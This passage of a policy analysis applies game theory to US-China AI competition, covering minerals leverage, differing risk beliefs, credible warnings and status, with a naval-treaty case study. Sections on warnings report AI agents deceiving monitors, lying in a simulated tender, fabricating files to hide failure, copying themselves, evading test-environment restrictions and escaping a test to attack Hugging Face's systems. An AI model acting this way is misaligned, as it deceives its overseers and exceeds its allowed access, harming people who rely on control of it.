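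The United States could invest to make up for its lack of minerals, but only slowly. The IEA estimates that meeting demand for magnet rare earths outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, roughly a fifth of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. Equipment and skill are harder to obtain than money. In a separate review of critical minerals, the IEA found that only one supplier outside China sells the equipment for an important process for improving magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

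### Trading one limit for another

A common cap on compute would constrain the United States long before it constrained China. A limit on releasing powerful open-weight models would constrain China more, because Chinese companies rely on open release to win users, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models. The United States might also want such a limit for safety, since users can remove an open model's safeguards and its developer cannot recall it after release.

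In the following example, each number is what a state gains or loses compared with having no agreement. The numbers are invented.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on compute only | −2 | +3 |
| Limit on open-weight release only | +3 | −2 |
| Both limits | +1 | +1 |

The United States rejects the first limit if it is offered alone, and China likewise rejects the second. Both accept the two limits together because each gains more from the other's concession than it loses from its own. Separate negotiations would therefore fail, but a single negotiation over both limits could succeed.

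Concern about relative gains doesn't necessarily block this deal. If each state subtracts ψ times its rival's gain from its own, as in the earlier formula, the deal is worth 1 − ψ to each, so both sign as long as ψ is below 1. An uneven deal would fail at a lower ψ. If it gave the United States 3 and China 1, China would refuse once ψ passed one third.

Getting both signatures doesn't mean that both will comply. Each state controls its own half of the bargain, so they face this game, with the American payoff first:

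| | China limits open release | China keeps releasing |
|---|---|---|
| **United States caps compute** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **United States keeps growing** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each state is tempted to break its half.

*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) calls AI competition a stag hunt instead, partly because one country's use of a model doesn't stop another from using it. That is true, but it doesn't determine the payoffs. In this example, both countries could run the same models, and each would still gain by cheating.

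Repetition can make complying worthwhile. Suppose that if one state breaks its half of the deal, a year later the other drops its own half and never returns. Cheating then brings 3 once and nothing afterwards, while complying brings 1 every year. If the deal has a chance *p* of surviving outside events each year, complying is worth 1/(1 − *p*) in total, which is at least 3 when *p* is two thirds or more. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years, it brings 3 + 3*p*, and *p* has to be at least 0.82 for complying to be worth as much.

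The United States could check China's half of the deal more easily than China could check the American half. China can't secretly release a model to the public, so the United States would notice a breach almost at once. An American company could hide extra chips for longer, although large data centres are visible in satellite images. China would therefore need more confidence in the deal's future, or some other way to punish a breach.

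### Rare earths as leverage

China already has a way to punish the United States that doesn't depend on AI. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, after the Biden administration expanded its chip controls. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, shortages forced carmakers to pause production at some plants (Jackson, 2025, *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback*).

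In October 2025, China announced export licence requirements for five more rare earths and a rule covering goods made abroad. According to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025), the rule applied to any product in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value. The United States has long applied its chip controls to foreign goods in a similar way. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of China's controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including over $1.5 trillion in the United States. This figure is the value of the goods that depend on a very small trade in these materials, not a forecast of losses.

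Trump responded by threatening a 100 percent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. Both governments then suspended their newest controls for a year, which shows that leverage over materials can win concessions on technology.

By late 2026, China had extended the truce without ending the threat.

| Chinese control | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium (April 2025) | In force, with licences case by case |
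| Five more rare earths, and goods made abroad (October 2025) | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (December 2024) | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports to American military users | In force |

The first two rows come from *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) on Global Rift, a little-known site that relays a report by S&P Global. Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) confirms the January date. The last two rows come from VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

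The latest events also show the limits of this leverage. The threat of renewed mineral controls didn't stop Washington from restricting remote access to chips in November 2026. China's Commerce Ministry said the new rule broke an understanding between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures, but then extended the pause on the gallium ban. Beijing may have been saving its leverage for the tariff talks, or it may have decided that another trade war would cost too much. By extending the pauses for only two months, it kept the option of reimposing the controls soon.

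Minerals could help enforce an agreement on AI and so ease the commitment problem. In the example above, the United States gains 3 by breaking its half of the agreement and 1 by keeping it, so a penalty of 2 removes the temptation. If China could impose that penalty by cutting magnet exports, it could accept the compute cap without relying on American goodwill. The United States could likewise deter China from breaking its half by threatening to withhold chips or software.

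Either threat weakens as the other side prepares for it. The IEA puts the net cost of stockpiling a year's supply of magnet rare earths at only about $200 million for all countries outside China. Existing and planned refineries outside China could process about two thirds of the rare earths that mines outside China should produce by 2035, but planned magnet factories could use only a third. Washington could therefore soon protect itself from a short cut-off, but would struggle with one that lasted for years. An agreement that relied on the threat of a cut-off would have to last long after American companies had started looking for other suppliers.

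### Whether compute outweighs the rest

The argument for trading one lead against another assumes that the leads are comparable in value, but they may not be. If AI systems become able to do AI research, the number of researchers a country has will depend mostly on its chips.

Suppose China has two human researchers for every American one. Each country then runs as many AI researchers of equal ability as its compute allows, which is 70 for the United States and 10 for China. The totals are now 71 and 12, so China's two-to-one lead has become an American lead of about six to one. If those researchers also find ways to improve the next generation of AI, the gap could keep growing. Robots and power plants would still help in building chip factories, but that help might come too late to close the gap.

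For anyone who expects this, a compute cap is a much larger concession than the example assumed. If the United States lost 6 from the cap instead of 2, the package would be worth −3 to it, and a limit on open models wouldn't be enough to get it to agree.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that how widely a country uses a new technology matters most, and that being the first to invent it matters less than people suppose. His theory, summarised in EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, concerns general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he says that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands in the Industrial Revolution because machinery and cheap iron spread gradually through its entire economy, not because of the spectacular growth of its cotton industry. In an interview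 reposted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), he says he expects AI to be a similar "diffusion marathon" lasting decades.

Ding's theory doesn't automatically favour China, because a larger share of Americans already use AI. It also depends on adoption having enough time to change who leads. The Wire China gives his dates for the first industrial revolution as 1760 to 1840. Over eighty years, a fast adopter has time to overtake a slower one that started ahead. It wouldn't have that time if automated research produced a decisive military advantage in three years. So the dispute is mainly about speed, and history can't settle it, because no earlier technology could do its own research.

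Washington and Beijing seem to favour different answers. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most capable systems and China as betting on wide use and cheap, "good enough" open models. Brookings specialist Kyle Chan similarly said in an interview that China "is running a different kind of race" (quoted in Culbreth, 2026, *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*).

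Differing beliefs can make a trade easier, since each side can give up what it values less. But trading a compute cap for a limit on open models would require each side to give up what its strategy depends on, which is compute for the United States and open release for China. A trade that suited these beliefs would have China limit its most advanced training in return for chips and markets that help it spread ordinary AI. That would leave the American lead in place, so Beijing would accept it only if it was confident that adoption would decide the outcome. China's costly effort to make its own advanced chips suggests that it lacks this confidence.

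## How different beliefs about catastrophic risk change the game

The United States and China may also disagree about how dangerous the race is, but the Roussel model gives both the same cost of lost control, *C*. Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs to later work, though they expect both the beliefs and how much each state knows about the other's to matter. Their formulas can already accommodate unequal beliefs, because each state can calculate its payoffs from its own estimate of *C*.

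### When one side is more worried than the other

In the example with a gap of 0.1, the leader estimates *C* at 2. The laggard's expected payoffs depend on its own estimate of *C*.

| | Laggard puts *C* at 2 | Laggard puts *C* at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Only the laggard races | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Only the leader races | −0.20 | −0.34 |
| Both race | −0.07 | −0.22 |

As before, a laggard that puts *C* at 2 races even if the leader pauses, but one that puts *C* at 3 would rather join the pause, though it would still race if the leader raced. The leader already prefers to match the laggard's choice in the same way, so the race becomes an assurance game. This happens once the laggard's estimate passes 2.79, even if the leader's beliefs and lead stay the same.

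The result is fragile, though. At an estimate of 3, the laggard gains only 0.02 by joining a pause instead of cheating, and loses 0.12 if it pauses while the leader races. If the two states choose at the same time, the laggard should pause only if it is at least 86 percent sure that the leader will. At an estimate of 5, it needs to be only 32 percent sure of this. A laggard that is barely worried enough to cooperate therefore needs very good verification.

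The leader also has to know that the laggard is worried, because it should pause only if it thinks the laggard is at least 37 percent likely to pause too. If Washington wrongly assumes that Beijing still puts *C* at 2, Washington will race, and Beijing will race in response.

Other combinations of beliefs give other results at the same gap.

| Leader's estimate of *C* | Laggard's estimate of *C* | Result |
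|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Both race |
| 2 | 3 | Assurance game |
| 0.3 | 3 | Both race |
| 5 | 2 | Leader pauses, laggard races |

A leader that puts *C* at 0.3 races even against a laggard that has stopped, so a worried laggard can't make up for a complacent leader. The last row is Subversion, in which the laggard has a 62 percent chance of winning. Subversion can't happen at this gap when the states share an estimate of *C*, but scientists who convince only their own government could bring it about.

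### Why the laggard discounts a warning

A leader in this position has a strong reason to persuade the laggard that the danger is greater than it thinks. If the laggard's estimate of the danger rises from 2 to 3 and both states then pause, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.32 to 0.73. But a leader that privately thought the danger was zero would also gain from a mutual pause (0.73 instead of 0.62), so it would have a reason to give the same warning.

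Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models this problem with an adviser who knows something that a decision-maker doesn't. The two want slightly different things, and the adviser can say anything without penalty.

Suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 100, every value is equally likely, and only the leader knows it. The laggard wants to slow down by that amount, and the leader wants the laggard to slow down by 10 more. If the laggard took reports literally, a leader that saw a danger of 40 would report 50. The laggard would learn to subtract 10, the leader would add more to compensate, and soon the laggard could learn nothing from exact reports.

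A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the leader reports only "low", for a danger below 30, or "high", for anything above. The laggard responds with the middle of each range, so it slows down by 15 or by 65. A leader that sees a danger of 20 wants the laggard to slow down by 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it has no reason to lie. At exactly 30 it wants 40, which is halfway between the two responses, so the boundary falls there. If the difference between what the two want grows beyond the 10 in this example, the boundary moves down, and once the difference reaches 25 the laggard ignores even this two-word message.

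The AI case is worse because, in the Roussel example, the leader wants the laggard to pause regardless of the danger. The leader's warnings may be honest, but the laggard can't distinguish them from those of a leader that only wants to protect its position.

How much a warning should count depends on how often it would be given if it were false. Suppose Chinese officials see a 20 percent chance that *C* is 5 and an 80 percent chance that it is 2. Their average estimate is 2.6, so they race. If American companies would warn them 90 percent of the time when *C* is 5 and 80 percent of the time when it is 2, a warning raises the probability they assign to 5 from 20 percent to only 22 percent. Their average becomes 2.66, and they still race. If the companies would warn them only 10 percent of the time when *C* is 2, a warning would raise that probability to 69 percent and the average to about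 4.1, well above the threshold.

Amodei's September essay shows the difficulty, since he asked for both slower development and measures to preserve the American lead. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Beijing is likely to weigh the competitive effects of such a proposal as well as its safety benefits.

In this model, the laggard would benefit from being misled about *C*. Even if *C* is really 2, the laggard does better when both sides pause than when both race. It should worry instead about a leader that issues warnings but keeps racing, which would leave the laggard with a payoff of −0.20, or about a pause that makes its inferiority permanent, which the model leaves out.

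### The leader sees the danger first

The leading AI power has the most to gain if its rival believes its warnings about catastrophic risk, and it also has the best evidence for them. In November 2026, Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their most advanced internal models might become too capable to release safely. According to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, Axios's sources said that some of these models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving human monitors misleading explanations. Beijing can't test these models, and it can easily dismiss anonymous accounts.

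In *China also thinks AI could kill us* (Mint, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, suggests that people at Chinese laboratories may have less to be frightened of so far. Some Chinese engineers in the report describe an existential threat as a distant concern.

That difference in experience should shrink. If Chinese models are four to eight months behind, their developers ought to meet much of the same behaviour within a year, and some of it has already appeared. Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents about *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks largely by themselves, and found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits placed on them. The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* describes a case in which agents using models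 from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their abilities to win a simulated business tender. In another case, agents hid a failure by fabricating files.

Most of these cases come from controlled experiments, many of which were designed to provoke failures. Reuters found no Chinese agent that had escaped onto the internet by itself. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American safety organisation, said they were the same warning signs that American laboratories see, "in less capable systems". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned that companies in China might not report a serious incident publicly.

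Evidence of danger can also encourage the laggard to race. When Anthropic released Mythos, which finds security flaws automatically, Beijing responded with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to Mint. In August, Z.ai said it had matched Mythos. Evidence that a system is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful, so it can raise *W*, the winner's advantage, as well as *C*. With *W* at 0.7 and *C* at 1.8, the laggard in the example would match a pause. If a warning raised *C* to 2.4 and *W* to 1, the laggard would race again, because its threshold for *C* would have risen from 1.65 to 2.79.

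### What Chinese officials have said about losing control

On 14 September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry complained about fearmongering over the dangers of AI. The same day, China published its most detailed account of those dangers, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

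TC260 sorts the risks into three groups. *Inherent* risks lie in the AI systems themselves, *application* risks come from using them, and *secondary* risks are the wider effects on society and the world. In the preface, TC260 calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself at an accelerating rate, because humans might not be able to predict and control its speed and direction. Zhao told The Indian Express that the framework also includes models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments.

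Official concern has grown with each version. The first, in September 2024, said it couldn't be ruled out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. According to NDTV's *Explained*, an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to threats to human survival.

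The framework is guidance, however, and breaking it isn't an offence. It asks developers to check safety during training but gives outside evaluators no legal right to be present. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public, although regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind those services. TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation the top priority. Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats the framework's second version as a statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks, and they may be more worried than the people they advise.

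More binding rules for agents may follow. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that a policy issued in May lists "operational loss of control" among the risks of agents and requires developers to be able to detect and block improper behaviour. It also reports that officials have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard.

Brian Tse, who runs the safety organisation Concordia AI, says in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. The difference in ranking may matter more than the agreement. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, accepts that people could lose control of AI but considers this unlikely in the near term, so it gives the problem medium-to-low priority.

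In the Roussel model, that is a disagreement about probability and not about *C*. Let *p* be the chance that a state which races and wins then loses control. In the example, the laggard should match a pause if

*p* × (1 + *C*) ≥ 0.57.

With *p* at 15 percent, *C* has to be at least 2.79, as before. For a laggard that believes *p* is 5 percent but expects the same gain in speed from racing, *C* has to be at least about 10.4. Two governments could therefore agree that losing control would be a disaster for humanity and still want different things because they disagree about *p*.

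They may also have different disasters in mind. On 13 September, the day before the framework came out, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on the dangers of AI. According to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*, he was mainly concerned about "hostile forces" that could use AI to spread rumours, steal secrets and attack computer systems. He also warned that countries ahead in AI might monopolise technical standards. A rival with better AI could do these harms to China, so in the model they belong in *W* and give China a reason to go faster.

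Some people in China favor slower AI development. Zeng Yi, a prominent AI scientist, signed the 2023 call for a pause, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for a halt. In February 2026 the state newspaper China Daily ran an article arguing that safety must come first in developing superintelligence, even if that makes the models somewhat less capable.

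In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that after an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But the warning may have reflected only the journal's own view, and it didn't call for slowing down.

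The same essay suggests that Chinese companies are coming to expect human-level AI but don't yet take superintelligence as seriously. Z.ai's behaviour would fit that. Its co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself, and promised to invest heavily in what he called "extreme safety governance". Z.ai apparently thinks the danger justifies spending money on safety but not stopping the work.

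### Divided voices in Washington

A Chinese official trying to work out whether Americans believe AI could cause a catastrophe would find plenty of evidence on both sides. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that people building advanced AI seriously believe it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). On 14 September, President Trump wrote of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that he said pleased only China. By then, Treasury Secretary Bessent was saying that the United States and China needed to discuss uncontrollable agents. In November, after meeting Xi, Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that superintelligence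 "may be too super".

Beijing could reasonably conclude that the American government doesn't put *C* very high, since a government that feared catastrophe would presumably act on that fear. In the example, a leader that puts *C* below 0.39 would race even if China stopped, so China would gain nothing by stopping.

The president's attack on the warnings makes it harder to suspect that they are a government plan to slow China down, since one would expect him to support such a plan. It also suggests that the researchers believe what they are saying, though they could still be wrong, and their employers could still profit if others believe the warnings.

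### What would make a warning credible

Stopping first is much better evidence than an essay that a leader is really worried, because a leader that wasn't worried would be less willing to do it. Suppose a leader that stops first can't make up the lost ground if the laggard races on. With a gap of 0.1, a leader that privately puts *C* at 0 would stop first only if it thought the laggard was at least 69 percent likely to follow. That threshold falls to 24 percent if the leader puts *C* at 2, and to about 2 percent if it puts *C* at 4.

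A pause is a weaker signal of danger when the leader is far ahead. With a gap of 0.3, the leader in the model would pause even if it put *C* at 0, so the laggard learns nothing about the danger from the pause. This is a problem for Amodei's plan to widen the American lead before slowing down, because a bigger lead would make the slowdown weaker evidence of danger.

Smaller sacrifices also show that somebody is sincerely afraid, though that person may still be mistaken. A company might delay a profitable product, admit that its own system had done harm, or support rules that cost it more than they cost its competitors, and a researcher might resign.

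Evidence that the laggard can check for itself avoids that problem. Liu Chong, of the Chinese state think tank CICIR, has asked American companies to go first by disclosing the risks they have found. The request is reasonable because the leader has seen more and is asking to be believed. If the companies refused, Beijing might suspect that they had little to show, although they would have other reasons for secrecy. A full account of how a model broke out of a test environment might teach others to build such a model or attack with it.

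A company could release the test without releasing the model. Chinese laboratories could then run the same test on their own systems, without having to trust anyone's description of the results. OpenAI has proposed international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Such standards would help both sides agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. But a weaker model may pass a test that a stronger one fails. A laggard would then find its own models safe and conclude that the leader had exaggerated the danger.

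Outside testers could examine the stronger models directly. The UK AI Security Institute already tests American and Chinese systems. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of one of the institute's test environments, according to NDTV. Beijing may not see a British institute that works closely with its American counterpart as neutral, but Beijing can repeat a test itself on an open-weight Chinese model.

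Chinese testers would also have to publish more. In July 2025, CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated two high risk and nine medium risk, but it didn't name the models behind most of the results, according to the newsletter ChinAI. Without the names, American officials can't learn much about a particular Chinese model's dangers.

Real accidents may persuade people who aren't convinced by warnings. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face found the more tightly restricted American models less useful for investigating the attack, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. China therefore didn't have to rely on OpenAI's word that something had gone wrong. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Chinese internet regulator, called for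 particular vigilance about frontier models that get out of test environments and attack real systems. Wang may have had other cases in mind too, but the description closely fits the Hugging Face attack.

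## Status and humiliation as reasons to refuse restraint

A government that takes the danger from AI seriously may still refuse a limit if signing it means publicly accepting second place. The payoffs considered so far include only the chance of winning the race and the harm from a catastrophe. Some scholars of international relations think states also want high rank for its own sake, and will give up some safety or wealth to get it.

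### Status, recognition and humiliation

The political scientist Jonathan Renshon defines *status* as shared beliefs about a state's importance, so a state can't raise its status just by announcing that it is a great power. It needs *recognition*, meaning that other states acknowledge its claim, for instance by deferring to the state or admitting it to their group. Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues (2019) discuss both ideas in an *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table* debate about Steven Ward's 2017 book *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers*.

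In *The Status of Status in World Politics*, MacDonald and Parent argue that the usual definition of status hides a conflict between standing and membership. Standing is a place in a ranking, so one state can rise only if another falls. Membership means belonging to a group, such as the great powers, which can admit a newcomer without expelling anyone. A leading AI power could therefore recognise a trailing one as a fellow superpower and still claim to be first.

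*Humiliation* is a public blow to status. Joslyn Barnhart's 2017 article *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* is about events that lead others to question a state's image.

Status is hard to measure. Renshon estimates it from the network of diplomatic ties between states, and finds that states with less status than their power would suggest are more likely to start wars and military disputes. But a state may open an embassy for trade as much as out of esteem, and Roren, in *International Security*, considers proxies like diplomatic ties questionable.

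### How an unequal limit could lead to a refusal

Larson and Shevchenko (2010), in *Status Seekers*, start from social identity theory, which explains why people want their group to compare well with others. They argue that a rising state can copy the leading states to join them, compete with them at what they already value, or persuade others to value something else. In AI, that could mean adopting American safety standards, building a better model than any American company, or arguing that cheap open models matter more than the most capable ones. Larson and Shevchenko expect a state to compete when the leading states won't accept it as one of them.

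Ward replies that the dates don't fit, because Germany and Japan began competing for empires in the 1890s, long before their elites gave up hope of acceptance. He thinks a state that has given up hope, a condition he calls *status immobility*, attacks the rules themselves by protesting against shared institutions or leaving them, partly to express anger. If he is right, a state still competing might sign a limit that improved its rank, while one that considers the system rigged might refuse even a generous limit.

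Applied to an AI agreement, Ward's argument would run as follows.

1. The agreement gives the laggard a lower limit than the leader.
2. The two numbers publish a ranking that anyone can understand, including people who know nothing about AI.
3. Nationalists cite the ranking as proof that the leader will never treat their country as an equal, and the public gets angry.
4. Leaders who favoured the agreement change their minds, give way to the nationalists or lose power to them.

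*The Consequences of Humiliation* (Barnhart 2020) supports part of this sequence. Barnhart finds that humiliated states are more aggressive than other states in similar situations and more likely to pursue advanced weapons and other symbols of recovery. An AI limit that humiliated the trailing power could therefore make it want advanced AI more. She also finds that leaders have domestic reasons to revive the memory of a humiliation, so its effects can last for decades. This complicates the third step, because a government may have encouraged the anger that it later describes as a constraint.

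### Status as a term in the payoff

Suppose an unequal limit would improve the trailing power's security by *G* compared with no agreement, but signing it would lower that power's status by *S*. The trailing power accepts only if *G* is greater than *S*. If *G* is 4 and *S* is 6, it refuses, even though the agreement would make it safer.

The leader could offer a payment *m* to make up the difference. But the public may think that the government has sold the country's rank, so each unit of payment could add *k* to the status cost. The laggard then accepts if

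*G* + *m* > *S* + *km*.

If *k* is 0, any payment above 2 is enough, but if *k* is 0.5, it has to be above 4. If *k* is 1 or more, no payment works, and when *k* is above 1, a larger payment makes the offer worse. Nobody has measured *k* for any state. It is probably lower for benefits that don't look like a price, such as joint research, than for cash.

In the Roussel model, even a small loss of status could change a laggard's choice. With a gap of 0.1, a laggard that puts *C* at 3 prefers to match the leader's pause, but by only 0.02, so it would race if pausing also meant a loss of status worth 0.03. Recognition for pausing could have the opposite effect. A laggard that puts *C* at 2 prefers racing by about 0.07, so recognition worth 0.08 would persuade it to pause, provided that it would lose the recognition if it cheated. Recognition wouldn't deter cheating by a laggard that expected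 to keep it secret.

The leader may also lose status by accepting restraint. A common cap formally treats both states alike, but the White House has set "global dominance" as its goal, and an American president who accepted parity with China would have to explain that at home.

### Japan and the naval treaties

In 1921 the United States invited the other main naval powers to Washington to stop a race to build battleships. Japan was spending nearly a third of its government budget on its navy and still couldn't build as fast as the United States. The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

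Japanese planners had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage instead of 60. Their rule of thumb was that an attacking fleet had to be 1.5 times as strong as the defender. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, just too weak to attack with confidence, but at 60 percent it would be 1.67 times as strong.

The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 percent because he expected an unrestricted race to leave Japan even further behind. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, from which their fleets could have threatened Japan. The delegation's chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji, bitterly opposed the ratio.

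Many people in Japan saw the naval treaties as a refusal to treat their country as an equal partner, according to Lumen Learning's *Fascism in Japan*. Other events supported that view. The Paris Peace Conference had turned down Japan's proposal for a racial equality clause in 1919, and Congress barred Japanese immigration in 1924. In 1931 Herbert Yardley, a former American codebreaker, revealed that his office had read Tokyo's secret instructions during the Washington talks, so the Americans had known how far Japan would give way.

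A conference in London extended the limits to smaller ships in April 1930.

| Tons allowed in 1930 | United States | Japan | Japan's share of the American figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

Japan got almost exactly the overall 70 percent its navy had asked for. The United States also agreed not to finish the last three of its 18 heavy cruisers before 1936, which would leave Japan with about 72 percent in that class until then.

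Katō Kanji, by then head of the Naval General Staff, still objected because he wanted more submarines and a formal 70 percent ratio in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overruled him, and opponents accused the government of violating the emperor's right to command the armed forces. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died the following year.

At talks in London in 1934, Japan demanded a "common upper limit" on the total tonnage of the leading navies. The United States and Britain refused. On 29 December Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and two years later it was free of the treaty's limits. Japan's prime minister, Okada Keisuke, was an admiral who had helped to get the London treaty accepted in 1930. By 1934 the navy had forced several other supporters of the treaties to retire.

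### Did Japan leave for status or for security?

Okada's change of course looks like a moderate giving way to hardliners, as in Ward's account. But Ward's main example from Japan is its withdrawal from the League of Nations in 1933, after the League rejected its justification for intervening in Manchuria. He attributes the withdrawal to status immobility and rejects strategic and economic explanations.

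Japan's rejection of the naval treaties has good explanations that don't involve status. E-International Relations' *Japan in the Interwar Years* emphasises industrial needs, and argues that the Depression turned Japanese policy away from trade and towards military control of resources. In March 1934 Congress authorised the US Navy to build up to its treaty limits, which it had not yet reached, so Japan's fleet was about to shrink relative to the American one. Japanese planners also wanted battleships far heavier than the 35,000-ton treaty limit. They hoped the United States wouldn't match them, because ships that size couldn't pass through the Panama Canal.

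The demand for parity is harder to explain by security alone, because the planners had calculated that 70 percent was enough for defence. But a navy that wanted to get out of the treaties had a reason to demand terms its rivals were sure to refuse.

Leaving the treaties was also a poor way for Japan to limit a much richer rival's naval lead. In 1940 Congress authorised a 70 percent expansion of the US Navy, which Japan could not match. Japan may have given up security for status, or its planners may simply have miscalculated.

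Japan's security gain was large in 1922, when the treaty ended an expensive race and came with the promise about bases. By 1934 the gain looked smaller to Tokyo and the loss of status had grown. Because both changes made Japan more likely to refuse, we can't tell from this case which mattered more. The case is better evidence that an unequal ratio gives opponents of an agreement something to campaign against. It also shows that narrowing the inequality may not satisfy them, since the London terms came within a quarter of a percentage point of the navy's overall target.

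### What China has said about equal footing

Larson and Shevchenko argue in *Prestige Matters* that China has long wanted to recover its great-power standing after a "century of humiliation" that began with the Opium War of 1839–42. They argue that dialogues and formal summits show China that it is a political equal, which makes it more willing to cooperate. They also predicted in 2010 that Beijing was more likely to let its currency rise out of self-interest than in response to humiliating demands from the US Congress or the International Monetary Fund.

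Chinese officials openly ask for equal treatment in AI. In May 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described China and the United States as major powers in AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* called them "two global powerhouses" and asked for cooperation "on the basis of mutual respect". In September Guo said that the two governments' new AI dialogue rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. None of these statements mentions the century of humiliation, so any link between that history and China's AI policy is an inference.

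This is weak evidence about AI in particular, because Beijing uses the same words about other subjects. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen in November, Xi wanted cooperation on drugs, illegal migration and fraud to follow "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". A call for fairness can also be a material demand if it means access to chips.

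Washington has granted some of this recognition while giving up little. After the May summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the world's "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", as TAG24 reported. In MacDonald and Parent's terms, he offered China membership without giving up America's standing as the leader. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his description of an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions made by AI. This understanding has a similar advantage because it sets one rule for both countries without ranking them.

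A state can also gain status by leading a new institution. Larson and Shevchenko recommend building new institutions with China, and in July 2025 China offered to host a world AI organisation in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang said that AI shouldn't become an "exclusive game" for a few countries or companies, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025). But he also complained about scarce chips and barriers to the movement of skilled people, so the proposal had material motives as well.

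### The name "super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, President Trump announced his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term and had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name.

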